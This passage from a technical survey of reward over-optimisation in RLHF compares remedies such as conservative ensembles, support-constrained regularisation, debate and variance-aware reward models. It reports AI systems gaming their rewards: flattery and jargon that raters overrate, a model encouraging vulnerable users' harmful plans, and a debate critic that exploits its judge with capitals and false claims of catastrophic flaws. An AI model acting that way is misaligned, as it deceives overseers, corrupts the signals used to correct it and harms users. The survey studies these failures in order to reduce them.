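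Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that a KL penalty does not depend on where the reward model is reliable. A policy can move a long way and still write responses that raters have compared many times, or move a short way and write responses that raters have never seen. A limit strict enough to prevent short moves into unseen responses will also prevent some of the long moves among well-compared ones.

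### Conservative ensembles

An ensemble of reward models trained with different random seeds can help distinguish reliable scores from those that are high by chance during optimisation. If one model scores a response much higher than the others do, the high score is probably a fitting error.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of five copies of a reward model: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The following example multiplies the variance by 0.5.

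| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Response B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.25, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

The mean selects A because of a single score of 3.0. The other two methods, which are called conservative, select B.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. They ran each test with correct labels and again with 25% of the labels reversed. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither conservative method showed overoptimisation. Using the mean avoided it when the labels were correct, but not when some were reversed.

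In the noisy condition, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model. This percentage depends on where the gold model's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the ensemble's minimum score beat those chosen by a single model about 58% of the time. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, responses chosen with the variance penalty won about 74% of the time.

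In reinforcement learning, the conservative methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The ensembles also remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, and a further test with 35% of the labels reversed gave similar results.

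The experiment also shows how the variance penalty works. With noisy labels, a policy trained on the copies' mean score moved towards responses on which the copies disagreed. The variance of their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training, but by only about 20% when the variance penalty was used.

Coste and colleagues imitated disagreement between raters by reversing labels at random, but real disagreement has different effects from random noise. Their results therefore show that conservative ensembles can work despite noisy labels, but not how they behave when raters want different things. Ensembles also cannot detect errors that all their reward models share, such as the reward for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

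Some methods estimate a reward model's uncertainty with less compute, such as training several small scoring heads on top of one language model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common methods on accuracy and on how well their stated confidence matches the results. The language model's size and prior training mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and the paper suggests that a model already tuned to predict rewards would have served them better. The comparison concerns uncertainty from limited data, which is separate from disagreement between raters.

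### Two uses for the minimum

Taking the minimum score over rater groups is the same calculation as taking it over retrained copies of a reward model, but the two address different problems. Suppose a developer scores three replies to the bereaved user in two ways, measuring every score as a gain over the starting model. The first uses two reward models, one trained on secular raters and one on religious raters. The second uses five copies of a reward model trained on the whole pool, which is 90% secular.

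| Reply | Secular and religious models | Minimum over groups | Five pooled copies | Minimum over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1.5 and −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Warm, with no assumption about faith | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Strange, unlike anything raters compared | 1.6 and 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.0 | −0.5 |

Taking the minimum over groups rejects the secular reply because religious users would dislike it, but selects the strange reply, which both group models happened to overrate. Taking the minimum over copies rejects the strange reply because its score varies widely between training runs. The secular reply is selected instead, since all five copies were trained on the same mostly secular pool and score it highly.

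To guard against both problems, the developer could train several copies of the reward model for each group and use the lowest score from any copy. If the copies disagreed about the strange reply here as well, the warm reply would score highest. With two groups and five copies each, this requires ten reward models, and each would learn from only part of the data. None of these minimums would screen out a flattering reply that every group overrates in every training run.

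### Keeping the policy where the reward is reliable

Dai and colleagues limit the policy to the kinds of responses in the reward model's training data. Their reward model outputs a score and also predicts which token would come next in those responses. If the policy chooses a token that this prediction treats as impossible, training gives that choice the lowest possible value. In theory, a policy that avoids such tokens receives the same values as in ordinary training, so the method does not hold it near the starting model.

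Dai and colleagues tested whether this boundary matters by pairing responses written during training with responses from the starting model and scoring both with a gold model. The proxy and the gold model ranked 75.9% of pairs the same way when the new response contained only supported tokens, and 58.1% when it contained an unsupported one. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued. The researchers report that their method prevented this kind of overoptimisation better than the alternatives they tried.

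The method does not correct errors on familiar responses. Flattery and jargon appear in ordinary comparisons, so a policy can exploit them without using an unsupported token. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so in practice a developer has to choose a probability cut-off.

The restriction could preserve representation bias. The five-country survey found that language models rarely write answers expressing traditional values. If no religious reply appeared in the comparisons, this method might discourage the policy from writing one, even if most of the target population would prefer it. The developer would first have to show raters such replies.

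Collecting fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses provides data on the kinds of responses it now produces. If the policy has learned to write answers that are far too long, raters can now reject them. The original raters can do this, because the missing information is about the responses. If the original pool is unrepresentative, the developer can recruit different people for the new round and reduce both errors.

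Each round of training moves the policy again, so the developer has to keep paying for new human comparisons. The evidence for how much these comparisons help is also indirect, since the earlier study of off-policy correction does not show how many a developer needs. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would still add much when the developer retrains the reward model regularly.

Fresh feedback also repeats raters' mistakes. Williams and colleagues used new ratings in each round, and their model still learned to encourage vulnerable users' harmful plans.

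### Helping the judge find mistakes

Clearer questions, more time and reference material can all reduce labelling error by helping human raters make better judgements. Debate aims to do the same by adding an opponent who looks for flaws in the response before the judge decides.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes a test of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with a language model as the judge. One model, Alice, proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a second model, Bob, criticises it. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice is right, and this decision provides the training reward. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer from the debate.

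The researchers chose problems with known answers so they could measure accuracy separately from the judge's approval. When Alice trained without an opponent, the judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and fell. With Bob, accuracy rose to a higher peak and levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy from the judge alone and the peak from training on the correct answers. If those peaks were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach 69%.

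Bob also learned to exploit the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary experiments that did not limit the length of his visible output. The researchers had to restrict that output, which may also have prevented him from explaining some real mistakes.

Debate helps when there is a mistake to find. An opponent can show that a proof is wrong or that a confident medical claim is false, and that criticism might also help a human rater. Debate cannot settle whether a mourner should get a religious reply. The test involved only mathematics and no human raters, so debate's value for open-ended writing is uncertain.

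Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something in the training process counters this. The same would apply to a fixed panel of human raters, however varied its members.

### Keeping disagreement as information

There is a good case, however, that rater diversity can help against overoptimisation, depending on what the developer does with the raters' disagreement. In the earlier example of dangerous medical advice, averaging the scores lost most of what the five doctors knew. But a pool of 100 laypeople would have made the same error and agreed with one another, so the developer would have seen no sign of it in their scores. Adding the doctors produces disagreement that the developer can detect.

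The size of the disagreement is only a weak warning here. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.44, so subtracting one standard deviation from the average reduces the overstatement from 1.9 points to 1.46. Knowing that the doctors are the ones who disagree is much more useful, because the developer can then ask them why or rely on their scores for medical questions.

A standard reward model keeps neither piece of information. In theory, small margins should at least indicate contested questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair. Under the paper's definition, raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

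Researchers measured whether a reward model's margins could be used to identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including those trained on every rater's label and those trained on majority votes. Training on all the labels may shrink the margins overall, but it did not enable these models to predict which new pairs would divide people.

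A mean-and-variance reward model tries to learn this directly. It describes the value of each response as a normal distribution, with a mean r for its average value and a standard deviation s for how much people differ about it. If these values are independent, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a number. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will choose A. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%.

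The researchers trained such models on which response each rater preferred and how strongly. The models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted choices about as accurately as standard models. A related model, which predicted the full range of ratings from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. This is better than guessing but far from reliable. The researchers did not train a policy against any of these models, so their results do not show that the models reduce overoptimisation.

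The researchers also read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people disagreed, and often found more than one reason. The level of detail in the responses was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. A developer who treats all disagreement as a sign of error will therefore often penalise differences in taste.

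### Why rater identities matter

A dataset that does not record who supplied each label loses much of the information about disagreement. If each person gives only one label, a 60% vote for A could mean either that everyone wavers between the options or that the population is divided.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can use anonymous comparisons to consistently recover how much rewards vary between people. M-estimators fit a model by minimising an average loss over the data, as most machine learning methods do. A consistent estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. Because no M-estimator has this property here, collecting more anonymous labels will not solve the problem.

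This proof does not apply if two labels from the same person are linked. The table shows what would happen if each rater judged the same pair twice without remembering their first answer.

| | Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | Half choose A 90% of the time, half 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels for A | 60% | 60% |
| Raters who choose A both times | 36% | 45% |

The difference between 45% and 36%, 0.09, is the variance of the choice rate in the divided population. Raters don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model can learn how one person's answers to different questions are correlated and then estimate what would happen if they did.

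Collecting one label per person gives the steadiest average but can't show how one person's answers relate to each other. If many raters each judged several pairs, and each rater's labels carried an anonymous code, the average would still be fairly stable and each person's answers would stay linked.

Having every type of user label every pair provides more information still. Shirali and colleagues show that unanimous votes can then reveal the average reward. If each type chooses according to its own Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are

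P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(sum of A's leads over B)

In the Pell Grant example, a panel might have four well-off students and one low-income student. Mentioning the grant has a lead of −1 for each well-off student and +20 for the low-income student, so the leads sum to 16. When the panel's votes are unanimous, they will almost always favour mentioning the grant, the option with the higher average utility, even though four of the five students slightly prefer to omit it.

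But the panel would agree only about once in 190 comparisons, so the rest would be wasted. Shirali and colleagues studied a broad class of methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. They prove that, with more than three types of user, any such method that reliably finds the policy with the best average reward must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. Separate reward models avoid this waste but require extra training.

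The researchers simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, while one trained on unanimous votes did so for 93.9%. This improvement concerns whose preferences the reward reflects. The experiment did not test how accurate the reward remained as optimisation increased.

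### Anchors for the variance

Even with a mean-and-variance model, a single vote share does not determine how divided people are. A 64% vote for A is consistent with means 1 apart and standard deviations of 2, and equally consistent with means 0.25 apart and standard deviations of 0.5, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number does not change the predicted choices.

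Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to individual responses. One records whether the response is above a fixed low level of quality, and the other whether it is above a fixed high level. Two such levels are enough to determine a response's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the levels are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low level and 50% put it above the high one, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2. If 98% put it above the low level and 50% above the high one, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only 1.

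In the reinforcement-learning test, the mean-and-variance model without anchors deteriorated as quickly as the majority-vote model, while the anchored versions remained stable and reached higher gold scores. This is the best evidence so far that modelling disagreement can help against overoptimisation, but it also suggests that adding a variance to the model is not enough alone.

However, the anchor labels in these experiments came from another reward model or from AI judges. This gave the anchored models information about quality that the others lacked, which alone might explain some of their advantage. Both labels for a response also came from a single score, so they contained no disagreement between people. Part of the estimated variance may reflect how hard that score was to predict. Anchors from a varied group of human raters would provide a better test.

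### When a penalty silences a minority

Once a developer can estimate disagreement, the obvious next step is to lower the reward of contested responses. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines this with a penalty for the model's own uncertainty:

adjusted value = μ / (1 + λ(α·s_m + β·s_h))

Here μ is the average estimated value of an action, s_m is the spread among several copies of the model, and s_h is the spread among raters. The other symbols set the strength of the penalty, and β here is not the KL coefficient.

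The method assumes that the reward is more likely to be wrong where either spread is large. Errors that everyone shares break this assumption. For example, take two responses with μ = 2, and λ, α and β all set to 1. A contested response with s_m = 0.2 and s_h = 1 gets an adjusted value of 0.91, while a flattering response that everyone overrates, with both spreads at 0.1, gets 1.67, so the penalty makes the shared mistake more attractive than the contested response.

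The formula also requires μ to be positive. If μ is −2, the same spreads give −0.91 and −1.67, so the more uncertain response ranks higher. Singha's proofs that the penalty works as intended cover only values of zero or more. A reward learned from comparisons has no natural zero, so a developer would have to choose one, and the choice could affect which response ranks higher.

Singha tested the method on small grid worlds and simulated robots, with three synthetic raters and no language model. In the largest grid, the agent visited misleading high-reward squares 274 times in the final 100 episodes, while an agent trained with a standard method visited them about 4,290 times. The first agent's average reward was 1.2, compared with about 166 for the standard agent. Most of that difference was intended, since the standard agent collected its reward from the misleading squares. But reaching the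 true goal earned a reward of 10, so the low average may also mean the agent often failed to reach it.

Penalising disagreement can produce unfair results even when the disagreement is measured accurately. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has an average value 3.2 higher than omitting it, but the students' values have a standard deviation of 8.4. Any penalty above 0.38 standard deviations therefore makes omission score higher. Low-income students lose the information because it matters much more to them than to others. If the developer's target is average utility, the penalty introduces an error that using the average alone would have avoided.

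Developers should therefore choose a remedy based on why raters disagree. When some raters object because an answer would help someone cause harm, as with jailbroken answers, lowering its reward makes sense. When people simply have different needs, the developer can personalise the answer or have the model ask what the user wants. However, if an AI judge supplies the reward, it may discourage the model from asking. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge scored responses to ambiguous requests, giving an average of 8.5 out of 10 to those that covered several interpretations and only 6.9 to those that asked for clarification.

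### Remedies compared

In the table, "rater mistakes" means judgements that raters would reject on reflection.

| Remedy | Representation bias | Rater mistakes | Fitting error | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sampling | Reduces it | Reduces those that differ between groups | Little direct effect | Kirk and colleagues' test of groups choosing a model, without optimisation |
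| Reweighting | Reduces it for groups already in the pool | Little effect | Usually increases it | Statistical theory |
| Worst case over groups | Protects the lowest-scoring group, given a zero point | Little effect | Increases it if groups have few comparisons | Theory; Shirali and colleagues prove that it needs more than comparisons |
| Separate rewards for groups or raters | Reduces it | Can encourage tailored flattery | Increases it if data are thin | Theory from Shirali and colleagues |
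| KL limit or early stopping | Limits its effects | Limits their effects | Limits its effects | Coste and colleagues' tests of different penalties |
| Conservative ensemble | No effect | No effect on shared mistakes | Reduces exploitation of errors that differ between copies | Coste and colleagues' gold-reward tests |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | Can preserve it | Little effect | Avoids errors on unfamiliar responses | Dai and colleagues' gold-reward tests |
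| Fresh comparisons | Reduces it only with better-chosen raters | Repeats them | Reduces it on the current policy's responses | Indirect, from off-policy correction |
| Debate | No direct effect | Reduces those an opponent can expose | Can reduce an AI judge's errors | Brown-Cohen and Kenton's mathematics tests |
| Mean-and-variance rewards with anchors | Show where people differ | Can reveal those that some raters notice | Can reduce exploitation | Fang and colleagues' gold-reward tests, with AI-generated anchors |
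| Penalty for model uncertainty and rater disagreement | Can suppress minority views | Misses shared mistakes | Reduces exploitation where uncertainty is visible | Singha's simulations, without language models |
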